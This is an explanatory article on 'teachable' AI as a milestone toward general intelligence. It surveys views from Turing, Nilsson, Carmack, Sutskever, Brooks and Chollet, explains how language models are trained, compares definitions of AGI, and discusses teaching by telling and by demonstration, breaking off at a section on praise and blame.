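# AI that learns by being taught, as a milestone toward general intelligence

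## The idea of a machine that can be taught

A teachable system is an AI system that gains lasting new skills when someone teaches it through interaction, whatever skills it starts with. Most tests of artificial intelligence measure what a system can already do, such as pass exams or win games. Some researchers give more weight to teachability as a milestone toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with the breadth of human ability. They want a machine that learns as a child or a new employee does, from people who explain, demonstrate and correct.

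John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games Doom and Quake, described the idea in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, an interview he gave after leaving Meta in December 2022 to work full-time on AGI at his own company, Keen Technologies. He said the point to reach is "the equivalent of a toddler", a conscious being that cannot do multiplication but that people can interact with and teach things "on some level". Large numbers of engineers, developmental psychologists and other scientists could then study it. He said the field did not yet have a system that could act even like a mouse or a cat.

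In the same interview, Carmack made a forecast about something more advanced than the toddler. He put the chance of "clear signs of life" of AGI in 2030 at perhaps 60%, up from 50-50 three or four years earlier, and at 95% by 2050. By signs of life he meant a being running on computers that most people would recognise as intelligent, conscious and roughly on the human level, whether or not it had much economic effect. He gave no date or probability for the toddler. His reasons also have more to do with whether a general learner is possible than with when it will come. Human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he put the brain's share at about 40 megabytes, so he expected the program to be a few tens of thousands of lines long, short enough for one person to write. He thought about half a dozen insights were still missing, and nobody can predict how long those will take.

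In September 2023 Carmack announced a partnership with Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward). According to *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), an announcement from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), the two kept Keen's target date and aimed for a "genuine AI prototype by 2030", including signs of life of AGI. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarises a talk in which Carmack described more modest work, a robot that plays a real Atari console through a camera and a robotic joystick. *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*, a post on the blog Notes by Lex about Carmack's notes for a talk, gives the size of his team as six. Carmack complained that researchers had grown too comfortable with "turn-based" simulations, in which the world waits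 for the program to move. The Atari robot addresses that complaint, but it learns from a game and has no teacher, so it gives little indication of how close Keen is to a machine that can be taught.

### Three other versions of the idea

The idea of a machine that can be taught is about as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated how long it would take to write by hand a program that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate would need fifty years, provided they discarded nothing. (The total is about a billion digits, which was also his upper guess at the storage the task required.) To find a quicker method, he considered how an adult mind develops. He distinguished the mind's initial state at birth, the education it receives, and other experience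 that isn't considered education. A programmer could write only the initial state, a program that simulates a child's mind, and leave the rest to teaching. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. As a first approximation, he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

Carmack's argument from DNA is similar to Turing's notebook analogy, and in both cases a short program may still be very hard to find. Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good, so he proposed to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

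Turing's simplest child machine learns from punishment and reward signals. Whatever happened shortly before a punishment becomes less likely to happen again, and whatever happened shortly before a reward becomes more likely. He pointed out that these definitions do not presuppose any feelings in the machine, so a reader can consider Carmack's toddler without deciding whether it is conscious. Turing had built one such machine and taught it a few things, but he admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

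Turing doubted that reward and punishment could be more than a part of teaching. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A yes or no carries at most one bit, so picking out one message among a million takes at least twenty signals (2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576). Turing imagined a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, and who ends up very sore. The teacher therefore also needs what he called "unemotional" channels for giving orders in some language. Rewards and punishments can first teach the machine to obey orders in this language, after which far fewer of them are needed. He did not think the pupil needed legs or eyes, because Helen Keller's education had shown him that teaching can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate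 in both directions.

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, turned the idea into a goal for the whole field in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*. He argued that real human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. Instead of building a special-purpose system for each job, he wanted researchers to build "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs that people do. These systems would start with built-in capabilities that he described as "minimal, although extensive", which is rather more than Turing had hoped would be needed. Adams, Arel and colleagues quote Nilsson's proposal in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) and adopt it as their own practical aim.

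In the same article, in a passage reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which AI programs must perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. The test measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample of jobs included paralegal, computer programmer, financial examiner, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. To colleagues who might call this far too difficult, he replied that humans do all of those things.

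The test fits the proposal less well than it first appears to, because it counts finished skills. A company that wrote a thousand separate programs for a thousand jobs, the route Nilsson rejected, could score as high as a company with one educable system. Nilsson also did not claim to know that education would work. Three years later, in the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) listed "educating" simple, child-like programs as one of six approaches that AI researchers had tried, with Turing's child programme as an example. Nilsson's answer to which approach would succeed was "wait and see".

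Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded, described the most recent version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *Ilya Sutskever*. He imagines producing "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go" but doesn't know very much. Its makers send it off to be a programmer or a doctor, and it learns the profession after release, by trial and error.

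Sutskever objected to the usual idea of AGI. He said the term arose as a reaction to "narrow" AI, such as chess programs that could only play chess, and so people came to mean by it a machine that can do everything. The standard way of training language models reinforced this idea, because more training made a model better at almost everything at once. By that standard, he told Patel, "a human being is not an AGI", because a person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning, which adds to earlier knowledge without destroying it. Patel suggested that Sutskever was defining AGI as a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that can already do every job, and Sutskever agreed. He expected a system that learns as well as a human in 5 to 20 years. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports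 that he clarified on 28 November that scaling up present methods would continue to bring improvements, though "something important" would still be missing.

| Version | What it knows at the start | How fast it learns | Who teaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmack's toddler | Less than a schoolchild; no multiplication | No rate given | People who interact with it, while specialists study it |
| Turing's child machine | As little as possible | With about as much teaching work as a human child | A human teacher, using rewards, punishments and language; other experience adds to this |
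| Nilsson's educable system | Built-in abilities, "minimal, although extensive" | No rate given | Left open |
| Sutskever's student | A bright teenager's foundation, but no profession | As well as a person, later better | Mostly the job itself, through trial and error |

A fifteen-year-old is much easier to teach than a toddler, because a pupil who already understands sentences can take in a rule in seconds that a pupil limited to approval and disapproval would need many attempts to find. Sutskever's student starts with that advantage. But Sutskever says little about the teacher. A system that learned a job purely from its own successes and failures would fit his description, but it wouldn't be teachable, because a teachable system has to gain something from a person who is trying to teach it.

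### Having a skill and acquiring one

All four versions depend on a distinction between skill and skill acquisition, which people do not separate in everyday talk about intelligence. Skill is how well a system performs a task at a given moment, and skill acquisition is how it becomes able to do a task it could not do before.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, played chess at a very high level but had almost no means of acquiring other skills. Adams and colleagues make the same complaint about Watson, the IBM system that defeated two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Moving its technology to insurance or call-center work would have required substantial reprogramming and human scoring of data. They compare this to performing brain surgery on a person for each new kind of task. Their first requirement for an AGI system is therefore that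 new tasks should not require reprogramming. The system may change a great deal over time, but it must make the changes itself.

Let *s*(*n*) be a system's score on a task after *n* lessons. Its initial skill is *s*(0), and its skill acquisition is the way *s*(*n*) rises as *n* grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that system A scores 90 out of 100 at processing insurance claims before any teaching and still scores 90 after twenty lessons, while system B goes from 10 to 85. An insurer that needs claims processed immediately should choose A. But if the insurer then replaces all its forms, A may drop to 30 and stay there, while B may need only another twenty lessons to recover. Their starting scores alone would not show this difference. Sample efficiency, which is how little experience or teaching a system needs to reach a given level, is measured by the smallest *n* at which *s*(*n*) reaches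 that level.

Sutskever illustrated the distinction to Patel with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel said the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem there is and then generate more. The analogy is persuasive about people, but it does not measure anything about models. It also does not explain what the second student has, which Sutskever called the "it" factor and did not define further.

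Skill and acquisition may be less separate than the notation suggests, because what a learner already knows affects how fast it learns. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but only after years of practice at seeing, and evolution may have supplied much of that ability before birth. Sutskever recalled that at five he could probably already recognise cars well enough to drive. The ten hours therefore cover only the last step. He accepted this explanation for vision and movement, but noted that people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which did not exist for most of human evolution. He argued to Patel that this suggests humans simply have a better way of learning. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since general abilities that evolved for other purposes could also help with mathematics.

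A system's good performance after a lesson does little by itself to show that it learned from the lesson. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes the "robot college student test" proposed by the researcher Ben Goertzel, in which a robot enrols in a human university, takes classes in the same way as humans, and gets its degree. This comes closer to teaching than Nilsson's test does, because it includes classes. Yet a system that knew the whole syllabus on the first day would graduate without learning anything.

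### How developers train and release a language model

The distinction is hard to apply to language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, because they learn an enormous amount before release and then, in one sense, stop learning. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The numbers inside the function, called weights, are random before training, and so is the output.

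Developers begin with pre-training, in which the network is given existing text and assigns probabilities to the next token. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. If the probability was 0.5, the error is about 0.7, and if it was 0.01, the error is about 4.6. The training program then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over a vast body of text. To predict text well, the network has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, and most of a model's general knowledge comes from this stage. Sutskever calls the quantity of data "staggering". He told Patel that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of that amount and knows much less, but somehow knows it more deeply.

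The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The developers might collect thousands of questions with good answers and, using the same mechanism as before, adjust the weights until the model tends to answer similarly.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, needs no example answer to copy. The model attempts a problem, perhaps in mathematics or programming, and may take thousands of steps before it offers a solution. A grader scores the result, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the steps behind high-scoring attempts more probable. This is essentially Turing's reward rule of 1950, and it has the weakness he described. Sutskever explained to Patel that in the simplest form of the method, the model learns nothing until the attempt is finished and scored. Developers can reduce this problem with a value function, which estimates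 how well an attempt is going while it is still under way, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Even so, the model learns relatively little from a long attempt. Patel contrasted this with how a senior researcher trains a junior one, by talking, showing code and showing how he thinks, without constructing a graded exercise for each point.

The developers then release the model, normally with its weights fixed. Every user gets the same weights, and a conversation does not change them.

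Users can still teach the model in a limited way through its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the user's instructions, any documents, and the conversation so far. Someone who pastes in three of her firm's letters and asks for a fourth will usually get one in the house style, even if nothing like those letters appeared in training. This is called in-context learning. The model improves at a task by using material in the context window, without the changes to its weights that training would make. The improvement doesn't carry over to a new conversation, which starts without the letters.

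Turing recognized that a learning machine might seem paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, yet learning changes them. He answered that learning changes only more modest rules, which are valid for a time, and he compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. While developers train a language model, the method of adjusting the weights is like the constitution, which stays fixed, and the weights are like ordinary laws, which change. Once the model is released, the weights are fixed too, and only the contents of the context window can change.

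Developers have two common ways around this. They can fine-tune the released model again on what it should have learned. This changes the weights, but it takes a separate round of training and risks catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. They can also leave the weights alone and rely on the harness, the software around a model that supplies its memory, tools and instructions. The harness can save notes from one conversation and put them back into the context window at the start of the next. The model can then still follow the house style of the letters after the weekend, provided that someone or something wrote it down and the software finds the note.

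## Choosing what the system must show

A harness that saves notes about a firm's house style lets a model write as well on Monday as it did on Friday. Whether this counts as learning the way a child or a new employee learns depends on six choices: what the system may know beforehand, what it must learn, who teaches it and how, how much teaching it gets, how long it must retain what it learned, and which human it has to match. Two people who make these choices differently can watch the same lesson and disagree about the result without either being wrong.

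Suppose a library sorts donated books into five bins: shelves, book sale, local history, repair and recycling. The staff follow 30 house rules that have never been published. One rule might be that any cookbook with handwritten notes goes to local history unless the binding is loose. A new volunteer learns the rules in six hours, mostly by sorting beside a librarian who explains them and corrects mistakes.

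### Brooks's four ages

An obvious way to define "like a child" is to name an age and list what children of that age can do. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave AI researchers four such goals: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought that the machines of the time fell well short of all four.

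Most of his list describes things children can already do. A two-year-old recognises an oddly built chair as a chair and can see that a rock would also do as a seat. A four-year-old takes turns in conversation, copes with unfinished sentences and can tell from people's gaze who is talking to whom. A six-year-old can tie shoelaces, use chopsticks and pick up a cat safely. An eight-year-old understands that another person may believe something false. Psychologists test this by letting a child watch someone see a toy in Box A and leave the room. The experimenter then moves the toy to Box B, and the child passes by predicting that the person will look in Box A on returning.

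Of Brooks's goals, only the one based on two-year-olds clearly involves learning. He observed that a child who has never come across a giraffe can recognise giraffes in any form after one drawing, photograph, stuffed toy or brief sight of the animal. In the dexterity goal, he mentioned that six-year-olds can cut vegetables and wipe tables "with a little instruction", but he did not describe the instruction. His language and social goals describe only abilities, although a pupil would need many of them to follow a teacher. A machine could therefore meet most of Brooks's goals with abilities its makers fixed before delivery.

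Brooks wanted the goals to be judged by competence rather than performance tests. By competence he meant a broad ability that informed people would recognise after spending a long time with both the machine and children of the right age. The Turing test had ended up with tournaments that poor chatbots won, and he thought competitions lead researchers to think alike and game the rules. He admitted that competence is a "much fuzzier" notion. Two informed judges could easily disagree, and a buyer could hardly use their impressions to settle a dispute with a vendor. However, spending a long time with the system clearly helps in judging teachability, because the judge can try to teach it something.

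### Chollet's measure

A year later, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, expressed a similar distrust of performance in mathematical terms. He pointed out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could presumably have learned many other things in the same way. A machine's skill does not support that inference, because its developers can increase its skill by building in knowledge or adding training data.

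His simplest example is a program that stores situations with good responses and handles each new situation by looking up the most similar one in memory. With unlimited data, such a program can master any video game but still have almost no ability to deal with anything unfamiliar. He saw a similar weakness in OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game *Dota 2*. It beat top human players, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

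Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. Each task contributes roughly this amount to the score:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system's training and starting knowledge together cover. The full formula averages over the tasks, weights each by how much the evaluator values it, and allows for the chance that learning fails.

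To put these quantities on one scale, Chollet used algorithmic complexity. The complexity *H*(*x*) of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Let *S* be the shortest program that performs the task well enough. The complexity of *S* given the untaught system, *H*(*S* | system), is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when it can use anything the system already contains. The system's priors are then the share of the solution that it starts with:

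priors = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | system)] ÷ *H*(*S*)

To measure experience, Chollet added up how much the data at each training step could reduce the length still missing, then divided the sum by *H*(*S*). Repeating a lesson adds nothing to the total of a fast learner that has already absorbed it, but it keeps adding to a slow learner's total, because each repetition offers information the slow learner still hasn't taken in.

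Suppose two systems learn the library's rules and both end up sorting 80% of books correctly, one after 50 corrections and the other after 5,000. Suppose also that the shortest adequate sorting program is 1,000 bits long, that each system starts with 200 of those bits, and that each correction offers 16 bits the system has not yet absorbed. Both systems then have priors of 0.2. The first has experience of 50 × 16 ÷ 1,000, or 0.8, and the second has 5,000 × 16 ÷ 1,000, or 80. Adding priors and experience gives denominators of 1 and 80.2, so if skill and generalization difficulty are equal, the first system scores about eighty times as high, even though both would get the same mark on a final exam.

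Suppose the developer had given the first system all 30 rules in advance. It would need no corrections and would sort better than either. But it would start with the solution, so generalization difficulty would fall to almost zero, and so would its score.

No general method exists for computing algorithmic complexity, and Chollet thought it impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully. He instead advised picking tasks that both systems can learn, fixing a level of skill that both can reach, making sure they start with similar knowledge, and comparing how much experience each needs. In the library, this means comparing 50 corrections with 5,000.

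Chollet did not claim that his definition of intelligence was the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday notion reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but describes such acquisition as one manifestation of intelligence, which is enough for judging a teachable system. The formula's more serious gap is that it ignores forgetting. In Chollet's basic set-up, the learner starts each new task with only its built-in knowledge, and the test uses a frozen copy of what it has just learned. A system that forgot everything overnight would therefore get the same score as one that remembered for years. Chollet noted that others could extend the set-up to lifelong learning.

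### The six choices

| Choice | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Only what humans have at birth | Anything except the lesson itself |
| What it must learn | A task unknown to the system and its developers, tested on new cases | New facts or preferences within a familiar task |
| Teacher and method | An ordinary person who talks, shows and corrects | Specialists, using any method |
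| Amount of teaching | No more than a person needs | As much as it takes |
| How long it lasts | Weeks, with other learning in between | Until the end of the conversation |
| Human comparison | An adult who gets the same lesson | A young child, or nobody |

**Prior knowledge.** Chollet wanted tests of human-like intelligence to assume only what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, which includes the expectation that objects persist, the recognition that some of them are agents with goals, and a basic grasp of small numbers and simple geometry. His tests would avoid language and even learned symbols such as arrows, so developers could not get a good score by building in knowledge. But a pupil without language can learn very little from a teacher, as Turing's argument about reward signals showed. This approach therefore suits research on a toddler machine better than practical use.

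Brooks gave a good reason for leniency in an earlier part of his essay, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*. He imagined a robot that cares for an elderly man at home. It may arrive knowing a lot about houses, ageing and family life, but it still has to adapt to this man and his house. When he starts forgetting nouns, the robot must learn his own roundabout ways of describing things, and Brooks doubted that a large data set about elderly people in general could teach it that. Libraries likewise expect a new volunteer to know what a cookbook is. Leniency is reasonable for such jobs if someone first tests the system without a lesson, because a widely read system will guess some of the rules.

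**What it must learn.** The more a system is allowed to know in advance, the more important it is that the lesson be new. Chollet required test tasks to be unknown to the developers as well as to the system, since a developer who knows a task can solve it and store the solution in the system. The library's unpublished rules largely meet this condition. Brooks imagined a much harder test, in which a planner has to design a hospital's dialysis ward as though nobody had ever built one. Some senior jobs do involve such work, but requiring a system to invent something new to humanity would set a standard that most human employees couldn't meet.

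The lenient setting is defensible because much everyday teaching is small, such as where the forms go or how a manager likes her reports, and a system that picks up these things is useful. But repeating a fact is weak evidence of a new skill. If the librarian says that atlases go to the book sale and then tests the system with an atlas, the generalization difficulty is zero. A better test uses books that never came up in the lesson, including some to which two rules apply.

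**Teacher and method.** In Chollet's paper, "curriculum" covers both teaching and the learner's own exploration. He observed that a better curriculum makes the same system show more intelligence, so any result is partly due to the teacher. Having an ordinary librarian teach both the machine and the volunteer keeps the teacher's contribution roughly equal. It also shows how much help the machine gets from engineers. Brooks recalled a remark that when AlphaGo, a Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it had the support of 200 engineers while Lee had a cup of coffee.

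Human pupils sometimes need specialists too. Helen Keller, Turing's example, had an exceptional teacher, and a rule against such teachers would have made her look unteachable. A sensible compromise is to allow any teacher but limit the methods to explaining, demonstrating, answering questions and correcting. The teacher may not rewrite the program or set up a new round of training by hand.

**Amount of teaching.** At one minute each, 50 corrections take less than an hour, while 5,000 take 83 hours, or about two working weeks. Few libraries would spend that long teaching a pupil when a volunteer needs six hours. Limiting the number of corrections also makes the result easier to interpret. After 5,000 corrected books, even Chollet's lookup program might have a close match in memory for almost every new donation, so its high score would be weak evidence that it had learned the rules.

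Someone who prefers no limit can reply that a system can be teachable without being sample-efficient. The owner of a taught machine may also be able to copy it, so that the 83 hours are needed only once. Copying saves less if every branch has its own rules. The right unit also depends on the job. Chollet listed computation, time, energy and risk as other things a learner might use efficiently. A librarian will mostly care about her own time, while the family of a frail man will care more about how many mistakes a care robot makes as it learns to lift him.

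**How long it lasts.** *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most concrete guidance. Its sample questions test whether a system can recall an address from earlier the same day, the name of a person it met yesterday, and the plot of a film it saw last weekend, and whether it can format a balance sheet to a standard mentioned earlier in the week. The paper also calls for the system to apply a user's rules and corrections consistently over time, without a reminder.

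A lesson that lasts for one conversation can still be useful, for example in handling a single delivery of books, but it doesn't make a system teachable, because a teachable system gains lasting skills. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the lack of lasting learning as a kind of amnesia that forces the system to relearn the context in every interaction. A Saturday volunteer has to remember the library's rules for at least a week, and probably learns other things in between, so a week is a reasonable minimum for how long the system should retain a lesson.

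**Human comparison.** For the library, the useful comparison is with an adult volunteer who gets the same lesson from the same librarian. A comparison with children, which "like a child" literally calls for, makes sense only for tasks that children learn and for machines that start with about as much knowledge as children do. A toddler could not learn 30 sorting rules in six hours, and beating one would be little achievement for a machine that has read millions of documents.

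Specifying which human the system is compared with matters as much as setting a strict standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grades definitions of AGI on how well they can settle a claim, and it gives Hendrycks and colleagues a high mark for specifying a "well-educated adult". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, criticises existing efforts for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

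### Consciousness as a separate requirement

Carmack told Dallas Innovates that the toddler-like AI he envisioned would be conscious as well as able to learn. Futurism noted that he offered no solid definition of machine consciousness, so it is hard to say what would meet that part of his description. His claim about learning can be tested without such a definition. A librarian can check whether a system still sorts correctly next Saturday without knowing whether it has experiences.

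Brooks also left open whether his imagined machines would need to be conscious. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) treats consciousness and intelligence as separate notions whose connection needs an argument, and takes its definition of intelligence from Chollet. If researchers showed that fast learning is impossible without consciousness, a machine that learned quickly from a lesson would be giving evidence that it is conscious. Without such a result, anyone who claims that a machine both learns fast and is conscious has to support each claim separately.

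### How definitions of AGI classify a novice

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* quotes an early definition of AGI that included learning to solve problems unknown to the system when it was created. Later definitions differ widely in how much weight they give to learning. Suppose a novice learns the library's rules from an ordinary librarian in six hours and remembers them for weeks, but can do little else yet.

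OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Like Nilsson's employment test, this definition measures finished skill, so the novice fails. The novice could qualify years later, after people had taught it enough jobs, but until then its ability to learn them doesn't count. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have also considered a financial test, under which AGI is AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also generate billions.

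Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, sort systems by performance and generality. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the lowest level of AI performance, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. Learning is part of generality, since general systems must also perform metacognitive tasks such as learning new skills (*Defining AI Agents*, 2026). The scheme therefore counts both learning and skill, but a system's level depends on the skill it already has.

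The novice has the metacognitive ability but cannot do the wide range of other tasks, so it would not count as general even at the Emerging level. Sutskever's bright fifteen-year-old probably would. However, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that Morris and colleagues also rated the AI systems of around 2024 as Emerging. A chatbot with vast knowledge and fixed weights would then have the same label as a teenager who knows little but learns fast, and a buyer could not tell from the label which of the two was being offered.

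Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities worth 10% each, and a score of 100% means AGI. General knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing mostly measure what a system already knows. Long-term memory storage, worth 10%, and "adaptation", worth 1%, test learning most directly. Their example of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule and hears only whether each choice was right. The test resembles the library lesson on a very small scale.

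If the novice earned full marks for long-term memory storage, working memory and on-the-spot reasoning, and nothing for the other seven abilities, it would score 30%. A system with full marks for everything except long-term memory storage would score 90%, although nobody could teach it anything that lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues use the 90% case to warn that the total can mislead, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. Because the definition covers both skill and learning, the separate scores are a better guide to teachability than the total.

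*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the ten scores so that strength in one ability compensates less for weakness in another. How much less depends on an adjustable exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average, and an exponent of 0 gives the geometric mean, which is zero whenever any score is zero. Under the geometric mean, the system that cannot retain a lesson drops from 90% to zero, but the novice also drops from 30% to zero. The method penalises an uneven profile whether the system lacks knowledge or the ability to learn.

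Goertzel's robot college student test, which MIRI quotes, comes closest to a test of teaching, and it settles several of the six choices. The teachers are ordinary lecturers, the amount of teaching is what students get, the lessons must last until the exams, and the comparison is with other students. The test does little to limit prior knowledge or ensure that the material is new, since most of a syllabus is in published textbooks. A system can earn the degree by learning or by using skills it already had, and the degree does not show which. The library novice would not be admitted to college, while Sutskever's student might be after a little more schooling.

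## Understanding a teacher

A librarian training a new volunteer has four main ways to teach him. She can tell him a rule, show him how she handles a book, let him see whether she approves, or correct a particular mistake. Each leaves something out, which the volunteer usually infers without noticing. A machine that infers the wrong thing learns a different lesson from the one she meant to teach.

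### Telling

In 1959 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a program called the advice taker in his paper *Programs with Common Sense*. He wanted people to be able to improve its behaviour just by making statements to it, without knowing how it worked. The program would store its knowledge as sentences in formal logic and act on what it deduced from them. In McCarthy's example, a man is at his desk at home, and his car is also at home. The program has stored the facts that people can walk around a home and drive around a county, and that the airport is in the same county. When someone adds that the man wants to be at the airport, the program should deduce that he must walk to the car and then drive.

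The advice taker was a proposal rather than a working system, and it relied on ordinary logic, in which a new statement can add conclusions but never cancel old ones. Telling the program that the car has a flat tyre would not stop it from concluding that the man can drive, unless the rule about driving already mentioned flat tyres. This is a problem for teaching because teachers often state a rule and add the exceptions later. The librarian may say on Monday that cookbooks with handwritten notes go to local history, and remember on Tuesday that those with loose bindings are an exception.

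John Laird and colleagues gave the modern version of the idea its name in a 2017 article, *Interactive Task Learning*. Most machine learning improves a system's performance on a task that programmers have already defined. In interactive task learning, the system learns from a person what the task is, including its goal, the permitted actions and any new words it needs. Laird's group at the University of Michigan built a system called Rosie that learns in this way through typed or spoken dialogue. When its teacher says "Store the red block" and Rosie has never heard of storing, the instruction becomes a procedure roughly as follows:

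1. Rosie works out the grammar of the sentence and matches "the red block" to an object that its camera sees.
2. It looks in memory for a procedure called "store", finds none and asks for the goal. The teacher answers that the block should be in the pantry and the pantry should be closed.
3. It searches for a sequence of familiar actions that would reach this goal. If it can't find one, it asks what to do next, and the teacher says "Open the pantry."
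4. It carries out each step until it sees that the goal holds.
5. It then works out why the steps succeeded. It keeps the conditions that mattered, such as the pantry having been closed, and drops those that didn't, such as the block being red. It stores the result as rules.

The next time someone asks Rosie to store a green block, it can do so without help. Rosie has learned games and puzzles in a similar way, from a teacher who describes the legal moves and the goal. It may play badly at first, but it starts with the rules and the goal, and it can reuse a term from one game in the next.

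Rosie's explanation step lets it generalise from a single example, which most machine learning cannot do. But engineers first had to supply the basic actions, the grammar and the knowledge of what each action causes, and Rosie cannot learn from teaching that goes beyond these. A language model, by contrast, understands almost any wording, and the main difficulty is what the teacher leaves out.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied such omissions in two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a program that searches the literature and writes reports. They picked out 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of these, the final question contained information missing from the original. The researchers had most often left out the scope of the question, such as a period or place (45% of the 176),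 followed by precise technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%). These cases show that people often realize what they should have said only when they see the wrong result. But because the study looked only at reworded questions, it doesn't measure how often people leave things out.

### Showing

A demonstration can convey things a teacher would struggle to put into words, such as how firmly to hold a book with a weak spine. The learner has to infer which parts of the teacher's behaviour matter and what they are for.

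The simplest method, behavioural cloning, skips this inference. Engineers record the situations the teacher met and the action she took in each, then train a network to predict the action from the situation. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* that such methods assume that teacher and learner can make the same movements, that their movements have the same effects, and that the learner can see exactly what the teacher saw and did. A robot with a two-fingered gripper, for example, cannot turn pages as a librarian does. Roboticists call the difficulty of translating between different bodies the correspondence problem.

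Copying also fails when the situation changes, even if the robot's body matches the teacher's. Suppose a robot imitates a sequence of 100 small movements, and each has a 99% chance of staying close enough to the original. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing without a slip is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. After a slip, the book is somewhere it never was in the demonstration, so the robot has no example of what to do and is likely to make things worse. In 2011 Stéphane Ross and colleagues published a remedy called DAgger, in which the learner attempts the task itself and the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner gets into. This gives the learner examples of how to recover, but it requires much more work from the expert.

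A learner that understands the goal needs fewer examples, because it can recover from mistakes without being shown how. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system looks for a reward function that makes the teacher's behaviour sensible, and then pursues that reward with its own movements. But one demonstration usually fits several goals. If the librarian puts a large atlas on the bottom of the trolley, she may be sorting by subject, protecting her back or using the nearest free space. The learner needs varied demonstrations, or some knowledge of what librarians want, to tell these apart.

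Children seem to look for goals from early on. Sigaud and colleagues cite a classic study in which tutors helped 30 children to build a block pyramid. The observers saw no case of blind copying. The children imitated only acts they could already do fairly well, and they used the demonstrations mainly to find out what came next. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2023) describes a scene modelled on a real experiment with toddlers. A father with his arms full of presents stands at a closet door, and his small son gets up and opens it, though the father has not shown him how. To help, the boy has to realise that his father wants the presents in the closet, that he would need a free hand to open it, and that he would drop something if he tried.

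### Praising and blaming

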